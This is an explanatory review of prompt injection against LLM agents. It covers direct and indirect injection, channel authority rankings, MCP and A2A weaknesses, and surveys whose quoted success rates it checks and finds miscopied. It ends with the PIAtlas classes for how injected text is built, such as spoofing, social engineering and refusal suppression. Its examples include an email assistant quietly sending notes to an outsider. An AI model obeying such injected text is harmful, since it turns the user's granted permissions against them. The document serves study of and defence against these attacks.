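# Catalogues of Prompt Injection and Protocol Attacks on LLM Agents

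## Prompt injection and the parts of an LLM agent

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model acts on text as an instruction when it should have treated that text as data. For example, if someone asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages, one message from a stranger might contain a request to send the notes of last week's meeting to an outside address. The assistant may find the notes, send them, and return a summary that mentions none of this. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into the mailbox, because the assistant uses permissions that its owner granted for other purposes.

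The assistant in this example is an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) that calls tools and reads their results in a loop to complete a task. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study that classifies such attacks, uses much the same example and names three parts of an attack. The request is the behaviour the attacker wants from the agent, here sending the notes. The delivery is the route by which the injected text reaches the model, here an email. The construction is the way the attacker words and formats the text. Similar attacks have worked against commercial products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot.

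### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives everything as one continuous sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word or less. The developer's instructions, the user's question, a stranger's email and the model's own earlier output all sit in that sequence. Developers label the parts with special markers that show where each one begins and whether it comes from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The markers are tokens too, so although training teaches the model to give them weight, nothing in the sequence forces it to.

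Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a problem that older software has largely solved. In SQL injection, a program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, and a malicious visitor types something that the database runs as part of the command. Programmers now prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared the two attacks and hoped for the same solution to prompt injection. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the post that this separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

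To measure how role markers affect a model's internal activations, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. The model's own reasoning scored 85% for "own reasoning" under the correct markers and 83% with all markers removed. The score was again 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in the marker for user text, so the false marker made almost no difference and the score depended on the style of the writing.

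The same measure correlated with real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier found the least confusion about the source and 70% where it found the most. A further test addressed cause. Rewording injected text to keep its argument but remove the style of the role it imitated cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representations. Their classifier cannot quite establish this, because a model might keep some other record of the marker that the classifier misses, though any such record did not protect the models they tested.

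Few people now expect a complete fix. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said publicly since late 2025 that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In the standard notation, the model's input, or context, is $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, $u$ is the user's message, and $d$ is a set of data segments such as retrieved documents, tool results and stored memories. The model should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ only as content. An attacker adds a text $x$ somewhere in $C$. If $x$ goes into $u$, the attack is direct prompt injection. The attacker is then the user, and the instructions the attack overrides are usually the developer's. If $x$ goes into a segment of $d$, the attack is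 indirect prompt injection, as in the email example, where the attacker never messages the assistant.

Damianakis and Psounis also write down what the attacker is after. Let $\mathcal{T}(C, x)$ be the context with the text added, $R$ the model's response to it, and $O$ the attacker's objective. The attacker looks for the $x$ that maximises

$$\Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}],$$

where JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether the response meets the objective in violation of the rules in force. The formula has a probability in it because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs. An injection that fails once may work on the next try.

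Many people say "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreak", which Willison (2024) complained about. A jailbreak tries to make a model produce content that its safety training taught it to refuse. Prompt injection overrides trusted instructions from a developer or a user, so it can't happen without them. If a customer gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor, that is injection but not a jailbreak, because no safety training forbids praising another shop. Using a role-play such as the "grandma" exploit to coax normally refused content out of a bare model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes Willison's test for telling the two apart, which is whether trusted and untrusted text have been joined together.

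One attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, for instance when hidden text in a web page makes an agent write forbidden material instead of the summary its user wanted. Usage still varies in borderline cases. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as injection if the user's message imitates a higher-ranking source, such as the system prompt. The definition affects what a catalogue includes. Damianakis and Psounis leave out benchmarks made of harmful requests with no instructions to override, which a looser definition would include.

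### The loop and its entry points

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes a loop that fits most agents. The application first gives the model a list of available tools, each with some documentation and the syntax for calling it. The model then either answers or generates a tool call, which names a tool and supplies values for its arguments. The application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a new message, and invokes the model again. The loop repeats until the model marks its turn as finished. Some calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are hard or impossible to reverse.

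Outside text can enter an agent's context before the user types anything. Tool descriptions are one source, since the person who writes a tool is often neither the application's developer nor its user. Installed skills are another. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, define a skill as a packaged extension made of lasting natural-language instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. Memory is a third, because many agents save notes from one session and load them into the next. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out early that an injection that makes the agent copy it into memory will still be there when a new session starts.

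More text arrives as the agent works. A search returns web pages, and Greshake and colleagues found that instructions on a page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser even when a human visitor could not see them. Text also comes from files, including source code from public repositories that a coding assistant reads for context. Other sources include emails, database records, anything else a tool returns, and messages from other agents working on part of the job. The result of each call stays in the conversation, so a sentence from an early step can affect a much later tool call.

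The user's own message can also contain injected text. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website hid extra text in whatever a visitor copied from it, and the visitor then pasted it all into ChatGPT. The injected text was part of the user message $u$, although the user was the victim.

### Who outranks whom

Model developers respond by ranking the channels by authority. Text from a lower channel should not override an instruction from a higher one, however commanding it sounds. Damianakis and Psounis condensed several vendors' documents into the order below, which is not an official standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), mentioned there, is an open protocol that connects LLM applications to external tools and data.

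| Authority | Channels |
|---|---|
| Absolute | Hard rules and safety training from the model's developer |
| Full | System prompt of the platform or model provider |
| High | Prompt of the application's developer or operator; tool schemas, except MCP descriptions |
| Medium | The end user's message and settings |
| Low or none | The model's own earlier turns and working notes (vendors differ) |
| None | Tool results, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from other agents, MCP resources and tool descriptions, automatically saved memory, text quoted inside a user's message |

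OpenAI's version has the same structure, with tool messages and quoted text at the bottom under the heading "No Authority". However, an instruction with authority can delegate some of it. For example, if a user tells an agent to follow the setup steps in a certain file, those steps gain authority. This exception makes the problem harder, because an agent that ignored every command it found in a document would be safe but often useless. The agent has to work out whether someone with the authority to do so has asked it to follow that text for that purpose.

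Two of the entry points, tool descriptions and skills, fit the ranking badly. Under OpenAI's scheme, a system or developer message lists the tools, so a tool description written by a third party is part of a high-authority message even though it deserves no authority. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *MCP-38* that models treat such text as system-level instruction when choosing a tool. Skills are a worse fit, in a way, because they consist of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. Classifying a skill as data would defeat its purpose, so the only question is whether its author deserved trust when someone installed it.

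The ranking is a training goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification. The measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest why a model might misjudge which channel it is reading.

### Two protocols: MCP and A2A

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, the protocol's software kits had more than 400 million downloads a month and the company's directory listed more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

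Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. It holds the conversation, coordinates the model and handles consent. For each outside service, the host creates a client, a connector that talks to exactly one server. The server provides the service, on the same machine or over the internet, and can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that the model decides to call, resources are data that the application loads, and prompts are message templates that the user selects. A glossary by the software company Zuplo notes that the server writes the content of these templates.

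By design, a server cannot read the whole conversation or look into other servers. This protects data from a server that tries to read more than it should, but it does much less against injection, because the host combines text from all the servers into one context, where the model sees every tool's description together. Shen and colleagues stress that these descriptions are free text which the protocol does not validate, and that the model uses them to choose its tools. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, implementers should distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. The specification also states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, which leaves enforcement to whoever builds the host.

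The protocol has also changed while people have been cataloguing attacks on it. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake and the sessions between client and server, so every request is now self-contained, according to the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026). It also deprecated sampling, which lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. Deprecated features will keep working for at least a year. A threat list written before then may contain entries about sessions that apply only to older deployments.

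MCP connects an agent to tools, while the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version appeared in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both protocols. An agent publishes an Agent Card, a structured file that states what the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Another agent reads the card and hands over a task, which has its own identifier so that both sides can follow its progress. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the agent that delegates the client and the agent that does the work the server, or remote agent. Each message between them carries the role "user" or "agent". A request from a client compromised by prompt injection therefore reaches the remote agent with the same label as a request that a person typed.

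### What an attack success rate counts

Most of the evidence about these attacks is reported as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal. The two ways of counting can give very different numbers. If an attack works on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a tester who allows three attempts per task will record a success on about 27% of tasks.

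An attack's success rate depends just as much on what the attacker asks for. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a public announcement of a workshop, written from planning notes that give the start as 10 a.m. One injection in the notes asks the model to drop the announcement and print a single unrelated word. Another asks for the announcement with the start moved to 11 a.m., which looks far more like the task the user requested. Gong and colleagues tested seven models on both kinds of attack. They counted a sample as a success if at least one of three attempts worked, and excluded errors that a model also made with no attack present. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, succeeded on 3.2% of the language tasks when the target was unrelated to the user's request and on 36.7% when it was a plausible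 wrong answer, so the first figure alone would give a misleading picture of the model's resistance.

Studies also differ on when an attack counts as successful. Dong and colleagues studied agents that put private details into tool calls. They recorded the arguments a model proposed but never sent them anywhere, so their disclosure rates measure attempted leaks. In a deployed system, a later check might have stopped the call.

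### From first examples to catalogues

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text, followed an instruction in the text instead. Willison named the problem prompt injection the next day, and users soon did the same thing to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot. In November Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two attacks on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with another, and prompt leaking, which gets the model to reveal its instructions. In all these cases the attacker typed to the model directly. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues considered attackers who do not, introduced the term indirect prompt injection, and demonstrated it against Bing Chat and code-completion tools. They also sorted the possible consequences into types of threat, such as fraud, intrusion and the theft of information.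 They classified threats rather than techniques because they expected a list of threats to remain useful as the techniques improved.

Their scheme was an early catalogue, a published list that sorts attacks into named categories. Testers need such lists because they cannot try every possible text. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that there are around $10^{250}$ possible texts only 50 tokens long. A technique is an entry specific enough to recognise in a real attack and general enough to cover many different wordings, such as falsely claiming authority.

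A catalogue's axis is the single question it uses to sort its entries. If a catalogue sorts by goal, the hostile email from the beginning belongs with every other attempt to steal data, including those that arrive through web pages. If it sorts by route, the email belongs with other attacks by email, whatever their goal. If it sorts by construction, the email's place depends on what the stranger wrote. A bare command would go in one category and a false claim to be the owner's manager in another. Dozens of catalogues now exist, and they mostly use different axes, so the same email appears under unrelated headings.

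## Surveys of the literature that list attack techniques

Researchers have built many of the catalogues by reading about attacks rather than carrying them out. They search for papers, discard the ones that don't fit, and sort the rest into named groups. Such a survey can cover years of other people's work, but its entries depend on which papers the researchers found and kept, and on how finely they divided them.

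### From search results to a list

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe their literature search in unusual detail in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. Their search string required each paper to contain a term for language models, a term for the attack and a term for security. On 4 August 2025 they ran it on nine databases and found 586 distinct studies, 495 of them from Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv.

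They then screened the titles, abstracts and keywords. A study had to be in English, date from January 2022 or later, run to at least four pages, deal specifically with prompt injection against language models, and offer an experiment, a theoretical analysis or a systematic method. This removed 478 studies and left 108. They added 20 more by snowballing, which means following references and citations from those papers until nothing new turned up. Two authors checked the 128 studies against a quality checklist and kept them all. The two then filled in a form for each study with details such as its attack techniques, defences and evaluation methods, and a third author checked the forms. The classification of attacks draws on these forms.

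Even this protocol has weaknesses. The search string included "jailbreak", which Geng and colleagues define as a different attack, so the selection relied heavily on sorting by hand afterwards. Their abstract describes the 128 studies as peer-reviewed, but their rules also allowed preprints. The quality check rejected no studies, so it adds little assurance.

Other surveys use different rules for which papers to include. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, excluded papers that discuss language models without addressing what is particular to agents. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, included such papers, arguing that an attack on a bare model can be carried over to an agent. A technique tested only on a chatbot could therefore appear in the second list but not the first.

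The size of the groups varies just as much. Xu and colleagues group 17 families of threats by where they originate: inside the agent, with an outside attacker, or in the agent's interactions with tools and other agents. Several of these families, such as poor reasoning, need no attacker. Indirect prompt injection is a single family, whereas Wang and colleagues devote an entire taxonomy to prompt injection. The number of entries in a catalogue is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks exist.

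The number of sources a survey reports can be unreliable too. Gulyamov, Gulyamov and colleagues report 45 primary sources in *Prompt Injection Attacks in Large Language Models and AI Agent Systems* (2026), but in the 2025 preprint of the same title they reported 142, or "over 120" in the abstract. Both versions cover January 2023 to October 2025 and sort attacks by vector, target system, sophistication and impact. They may have narrowed their definition of a primary source between versions, but the classification stayed the same with 97 fewer sources, so the larger number was not a good guide to how much evidence supported it.

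### Over thirty techniques in four domains

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, June 2025) is one of the broadest lists. It catalogues over thirty techniques in four domains: input manipulation, model compromise, system and privacy attacks, and protocol vulnerabilities. Its outline has no section on how the literature was searched, so readers can't tell why it covers these papers and not others.

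Input manipulation covers attacks that tamper with what the model receives. The summary table for this domain lists 17 studies, only four of them labelled "prompt-based". They cover the early attacks on GPT-3 by Perez and Ribeiro, injections that make an application run harmful database commands, instructions hidden in images or sounds, and indirect injections that adapt to defences. Eight more are jailbreaks, including one that fills a long prompt with hundreds of examples of bad behaviour and several that generate and test jailbreaks automatically.

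The remaining five are labelled "adversarial and evasion". Two of them would normally count as prompt injection, so a reader who looked for injection attacks only under "prompt-based" would miss them. One plants instructions in what a phone-operating agent sees on its screen, and the other plants them in the prompts or stored history of agents that handle blockchain transactions.

Model compromise mostly means backdoors and poisoning. A backdoor is a hidden trigger built into a model or a reusable prompt, so that the system behaves normally until the trigger appears. Poisoning corrupts training data, documents that the model searches, or an agent's memory. In one entry from 2020, which doesn't involve agents, fifty planted training examples made a sentiment classifier misjudge any text that mentioned James Bond. Attacks on training require access that the sender of a hostile email doesn't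 have. Poisoned memories and documents are much closer to indirect injection, because the harmful text reaches the model while it is working.

The system and privacy domain includes side channels, which reveal secrets through by-products of a computation such as its timing, and membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Neither involves an injected instruction. Retrieval poisoning appears both here and under model compromise. The fourth domain covers weaknesses in MCP, A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Network Protocol.

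The four domains are defined by different criteria. "Input manipulation" describes what an attacker does, "model compromise" describes what is damaged, and "protocol vulnerabilities" describes where the weakness is. A malicious instruction in an MCP tool description could therefore reasonably go under either input manipulation or protocol vulnerabilities. The scheme works as an overview of what might go wrong with an agent, but its count of "over thirty" includes attacks other than prompt injection.

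Some entries are also only loosely connected to agents. Three of the 17 input-manipulation studies attacked image generators, which don't call tools or plan tasks. Ferrag and colleagues suggest how an attacker might use something similar against an agent that handles images or relies on text prompts. Threat modelling needs such conjectures, but the table lists them alongside attacks that researchers have demonstrated on working agents, without distinguishing the two.

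### A catalogue for coding assistants

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) gives a narrower list, covering assistants that read a code project, run commands and edit files. Maloyan and Namiot searched four databases for work published from January 2024 to December 2025 and kept 78 of the 183 results. Each source had to deal with language models that use tools or outside data, present a new attack, defence or evaluation, and either be peer-reviewed or come from an established venue or preprint server.

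They describe each attack in three ways:

| Dimension | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Direct, indirect, protocol-level | A user's message; a code comment; a tool description |
| Modality | Text, semantic, multimodal | A claim of authority; an implied command; text in a screenshot |
| Propagation | Single-shot, persistent, viral | One bad answer; altered settings; spread through code packages |

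Four of the protocol-level entries recur throughout the literature on MCP. Tool poisoning places instructions for the model in a tool's description. A rug pull changes a tool after the user has approved it. Shadowing uses one tool's description to alter how the agent uses another. Tool squatting gives a malicious tool a name very similar to a trusted tool's.

An attack can have labels from all three dimensions. For example, many coding assistants read a rules file, a text file in the project that tells them how to behave. If an attacker plants instructions in that file and the assistant then changes its own settings, the attack is indirect in delivery, text-based in modality and persistent in propagation. Propagation is the most useful addition because an attack that spoils one answer and an attack that copies itself into other projects may use nearly the same words but require very different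 responses.

There is no obvious way to count attack techniques. Maloyan and Namiot give 42 techniques and 18 defences in their abstract, but 31 techniques and 12 defences in the body of the paper. Their taxonomy has 33 lowest-level entries, six of which describe how an attack lasts or spreads. The paper doesn't explain these differences.

The 78 sources are hard to identify as well. The abstract dates them from 2021 to 2026, a wider range than the search period. The reference list has 79 entries, including six product documents, about twenty works from before 2024, and one paper that appears twice under different authors. At most about fifty entries could have met the survey's own rules. The figure of 78 may simply be a count of the references, since the whole list is almost the same length.

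One of their findings has a similar problem. They report that 73% of "tested platforms" fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, such as the one between the user's instructions and a tool's output. But they state that they ran no replication experiments, and their comparison covers five platforms, so 73% cannot be a share of those platforms.

### Hand-written and optimised attacks

Wang and colleagues ask how the attacker produced the injected text. They searched Google Scholar by hand with two phrases, left out papers on jailbreaking, and had 37 attack papers when they stopped on 20 October 2025. A parallel search found 41 papers on defences.

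In 23 of the 37 attack papers, the attacker relies on manual design or general knowledge of how models behave. Sixteen use templates written by hand, three have another language model write the text, and four hide the instruction in an encoding or in the structure of a file. The other 14 papers use optimisation, in which a program tries many candidate texts and repeatedly improves the best ones. Six of these use gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would affect the output and require access to the model's internals. The other eight need only feedback, such as the model's answers or a score.

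This division shows what testers have been leaving out. Although 14 of the 37 papers use optimisation, all five benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined test defences with fixed templates. A defence can do well on such a benchmark without having faced an attacker who searches for its weaknesses.

The survey's category names do not describe their contents exactly. The hand-written group includes two papers in which the attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning a model's training data. Those attacks have less in common with a hostile email than many of the jailbreaks the survey excludes do.

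Their most important point concerns tasks that legitimately depend on what the agent reads. They call a task context-dependent if the agent's action $a_t$ at step $t$ must depend on the observation $o_{t-1}$ that the environment returned just before. Examples include following a file's setup steps at the user's request and choosing between two actions according to the weather forecast.

Many defences check the agent's actions against the user's original request and treat any other influence as suspect. By the survey's count, 34 of the 41 defences can't support context-dependent tasks, although its table marks five of the 34 as usable for such tasks if a person helps. Benchmarks have hidden this limitation, because a defence that blocks all outside influence looks both safe and useful if every test task is fully specified in the user's message.

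To test the point, they designed attacks on five things that an agent may need to take from its environment: the choice of tool, the values it passes to the tool, the branch of an if-then instruction, the result of a calculation, and instructions that the user has told it to follow. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, the strongest defences stopped nearly all attacks on the choice of tool and on instructions the user had told the agent to follow, but did little against the other three kinds. One of those defences, Progent, also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell below 0.3.

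These attacks fit poorly into the survey's taxonomy. A fake weather forecast may contain no instruction, so it barely fits the definition of prompt injection. Which part of the agent's decision it corrupts matters much more than whether the attacker wrote it by hand or with a program. Setup steps in a file are hard to classify for a different reason, because readers can't tell from the catalogued text alone what the user delegated to the agent.

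### Checking quoted success rates

Surveys often put attack success rates from several papers side by side. Ferrag and colleagues open with a table of eight such rates, ranging from "at least 50%" to 100%, and take them as evidence of how vulnerable agent workflows have become. Only three of the eight come from tests on agents. The 100% rate is for a backdoor that researchers planted in LLaMA-7B by poisoning 3% of a dataset about emotions, and a 92% rate is for jailbreaks of GPT-3.5. The lowest rate is for indirect injection, but the attackers in that experiment had to get past eight defences, so the table does not show that indirect injection is the mildest threat.

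Studies also define success differently. Geng and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model's output is at least 70% similar to what the attacker wanted. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether coding editors would run an attacker's commands, and counted a success even when the commands did not achieve their full effect.

Copying figures from other papers introduces further errors. Maloyan and Namiot take figures for attacks on coding editors from Liu and colleagues, and figures for attacks on defences from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The latter paper used adaptive attackers, who revise their attempts after seeing how a defence responds. Several of the copied figures differ from the originals.

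| Attack or defence | Maloyan and Namiot | Original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft through a coding editor | 84%, the highest | 55.6%, the lowest of 11 categories |
| Persistence through a coding editor | 41%, the lowest | 62.7% |
| Protect AI detector | 93% | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | 91% | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | 89% | 71% |
| Model Armor | 78% | Over 90% |
| TaskTracker | 85% | Not among the defences tested |
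| Instruction detection | 82% | Not among the defences tested |

In the first two rows, Maloyan and Namiot attach 41% and 84% to attackers' goals, but Liu and colleagues report these as the lowest and highest rates across editors, models and projects. The 84% is for the editor Cursor on its most vulnerable project, and the 41% is for GitHub Copilot running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maloyan and Namiot probably misread the paper, since the numbers exactly match its overall extremes, though an earlier version might have had different results by goal. The error makes the least successful category look like the most successful. The survey also omits an important condition, that the researchers had set both editors to run commands without asking the user.

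The errors about defences also change their ranking. In the original study, PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other three detectors, but Model Armor looks strongest in the survey's table. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable between defences, because they followed each defence's own test procedure. Elsewhere, Maloyan and Namiot write that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against all 12 defences in that study, but Nasr and colleagues claim this only for most of them.

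Maloyan and Namiot use the figure of 85% for two different quantities. Their abstract says that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against the best defences, although three of the six rates in their table are 85% or lower. Later they give "85%+" as the share of attack types that compromised at least one platform in a benchmark of MCP attacks. An attack type counts in full toward this second figure even if it failed on every platform but one.

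Gulyamov and colleagues state in their abstract that five crafted documents can manipulate a model's responses 90% of the time. They explain later that such documents affect only the answers that retrieve them, and that attackers write them to match particular questions. Without that context, the figure can mislead, because a reader might think five documents would corrupt 90% of answers on any subject.

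Two surveys can quote correct figures for the same defence and leave readers with opposite impressions, because results can differ widely between studies. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Wang and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's choice of tool to near zero. Nasr and colleagues, testing a different model on different tasks, got past it 76% of the time with an adaptive attack that used no knowledge of the defence, and 95% with one that did.

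Errors are harder to find when surveys cite one another. Maloyan and Namiot cite Ferrag and colleagues for an attack that used GitHub issues to reach private code, but Ferrag and colleagues took the case from the security company Invariant Labs. A reader who wants to check the details has to follow two citations to reach the source.

### What surveys can and cannot establish

The lists are still useful to someone planning a test. A team that has thought only about hostile web pages can learn from Maloyan and Namiot that code comments, package files and tool descriptions also carry instructions. Exact percentages matter much less for listing a technique than for ranking it. A tester has reason to try any technique that researchers have made work even once.

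Surveys also provide a shared vocabulary for attacks and sometimes explain their causes. Xu and colleagues attribute both indirect injection and jailbreaking to "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to keep commands separate from content. If they are right, a defence that restored the boundary would help against both, even though most catalogues list them separately.

The number of papers about an attack doesn't show how common the attack is, because it reflects what researchers find interesting and easy to study. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, four cover attacks on AI systems that review scientific papers and only one covers attacks on a coding agent. That difference probably reflects academics' interest in peer review rather than how often attackers target each kind of system. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that published work also leaves out attacks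 that someone has used and kept secret.

Surveys also cannot measure current risk. The literature they cover ends in 2025, and some of the success rates come from models that were already old by then. Vendors fix individual flaws, but the papers describing those flaws continue to be read and cited. Maloyan and Namiot rate GitHub Copilot's vulnerability as high, partly because of a flaw that let injected text switch off its approval prompts. They note that Microsoft patched this flaw in August 2025, five months before their survey appeared.

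## A classification by how the injected text is built

Surveys collect published attacks and then sort them, which is one reason their categories overlap. In October 2026 Damianakis and Psounis published PIAtlas, a taxonomy that starts from the model instead. They asked what a model must determine before it acts on an instruction in its context, and which part of an injected text affects each determination. This gave them six classes, based only on how the injected text is built.

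### Earlier classifications by construction

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, made an early attempt to divide injected text into parts. Their automated attack tool, HouYi, builds it from a framework, a separator and a disruptor. According to a later survey, *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), the framework fits the input format that the application expects, the separator makes the model treat what follows as commands, and the disruptor states what the attacker wants. The disruptor depends mostly on the goal, and the HouYi paper pairs it with five scenarios, such as leaking the prompt or generating spam. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), which tested models with a modified HouYi, instead defines the framework as the user's own legitimate task.

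HackAPrompt, also from 2023, lists 29 techniques collected from the literature and a public competition. It links them by "kind of" and "part of" relations but does not derive them from a model of how injection works. Damianakis and Psounis note that the list has no class for social engineering and that its entries overlap.

Open-Prompt-Injection, a 2024 benchmark, is more formal. It defines five ways to combine an attacker's instruction with the text around it, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, reused for agents. All five fit one pattern,

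$$\tilde{x} = x^t \oplus z \oplus x^e,$$

where $x^t$ is the original text, $x^e$ is the injected instruction, $\oplus$ joins strings, and $z$ is whatever the attacker puts between them. In the naive attack $z$ is empty. In the next three it is special characters, text that tells the model to disregard its context, or a fake statement that the task is complete. The combined attack uses all of these. Zhang and colleagues applied the same five to direct injection, where $x^t$ is the user's message, and to indirect injection, where it is a tool's response, so the construction did not have to change with the route. But five compositions are a small sample of what attackers write, and Damianakis and Psounis find only two of their six classes in them.

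### Six decisions and six classes

Damianakis and Psounis describe six decisions that a model makes about an instruction it finds in its context. The model works out what the text says and who it comes from. It recognises the text as an instruction and ranks it against its existing ones. It then decides why it should comply, whether the request is acceptable in the current situation, and what form its reply should take. They offer this as a simplified description of behaviour, not of the model's architecture. Each decision depends on a different part of the injected text, which the attacker can change without changing the request, and the classification has one class for each part.

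**Obfuscation** changes the form of an instruction but keeps its meaning, for instance by encoding it, translating it, or splitting it into pieces. This works because models can interpret many forms that detectors can't. Detectors often handle only plain English, and the attack examples used in training include few that are encoded or reworded. Defences against obfuscation decode text before inspecting it, or filter out encodings and text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability.

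**Structural spoofing** makes injected text appear to come from a different source. Post-training, in which developers teach a model to hold conversations and follow instructions, also teaches it to rely on the format of a conversation. The model can then give a fake system message, earlier turn or tool result the same authority as a real one. Defenders respond by separating trusted from untrusted text with delimiters, special marking, or separate fields for instructions and data.

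**Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction itself, including its rank among other instructions, its place in the user's task, its emphasis and its grammatical form. It exploits models' tendency to follow instructions and the weak separation between instructions and data. Developers can train models to respect the priority order of input channels, and detectors can look for signs that the model has switched from the user's task to another, known as task drift.

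**Social engineering** gives the model a different reason to comply, such as authority, urgency or flattery. This works on models because they learn from human writing, in which people yield to these appeals, and because later training rewards models for being helpful. The defences are training models to resist persuasion and checking claims of authority outside the prompt.

**Scenario framing** changes the context in which the model evaluates a request. Post-training gives the model a default role as an assistant with certain rules, and its safety behaviour partly depends on that role. The injected text replaces this default with a persona, a simulation or a piece of fiction, which models are good at adopting. Developers can train a model to behave consistently across such frames, or limit the personas it will adopt.

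**Output coercion** changes the form of the response by dictating its opening, forbidding a refusal or imposing a rigid format. A model generates each token from the ones before it, so once it has started to comply, it tends to continue. Defenders can classify the output, check it against a required schema, or restrict who may supply the start of a reply.

To derive the six classes, Damianakis and Psounis drew on how developers train and prompt models, how models imitate human text, and known attacks from the literature and their own corpus. Fitting attacks from those same sources therefore supports the classes less than a successful prediction would.

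### Techniques and sub-techniques

PIAtlas sorts injected text into 6 classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A class corresponds to the part of the text that changes, a technique is one way of changing it, and a sub-technique is a recognisable form that the technique takes in real text. For example, flattery is a sub-technique of emotional appeal, which is a technique in the social engineering class. A single criterion divides each class into its techniques.

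| Class | Techniques | What separates them | One example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 7 | The property of the instruction that changes | Override |
| Structural spoofing | 5 | The trusted element that the text imitates | Fabricated dialogue |
| Obfuscation | 8 | The layer of form that changes, or the masking added | Language switching |
| Social engineering | 7 | The principle of persuasion | Urgency and threat |
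| Scenario framing | 4 | The part of the situation replaced | Persona |
| Output coercion | 3 | The part of the response constrained | Refusal suppression |

A new technique must meet four criteria. It must be visible in the attacker's text. It must change the part its class covers while the request, delivery and search method stay the same. It must act on the model that follows the instruction, not only on a human reader or a separate detector. Finally, no existing technique in the class may already cover it. A sub-technique only needs to appear in one public source, dataset or incident.

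Damianakis and Psounis consider the list of output coercion techniques complete at this level of detail, because a response has only so many parts to constrain. They say the same of the lists for structural spoofing and scenario framing. They leave the lists for instruction manipulation and social engineering open, because people may find new properties of an instruction to alter or new tactics of persuasion.

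### The tests and the hard cases

An annotator can test for each class using the text alone, without guessing what the attacker intended. The test compares the text with a bare command that makes the same request. A text belongs to a class if the part that defines the class has a different value than in the bare command. The annotator labels spans, the shortest stretches of text that change one part, so one attack can belong to several classes.

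Annotators apply the tests in a fixed order. They decode any hidden text first, since they can't judge an instruction they can't read. They then check for structural spoofing, output coercion, scenario framing and social engineering, and assign instruction manipulation last. Even a bare command that changes nothing receives this last label, so instruction manipulation is partly a default category and is less informative about an attack than the other five.

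Many phrases could fit two classes. The general rule is to classify a phrase by which part of the text it changes, and Damianakis and Psounis spell out the recurring cases.

| Case | Class | Similar case | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting that imitates an authority | Structural spoofing | A claim of authority in prose | Social engineering |
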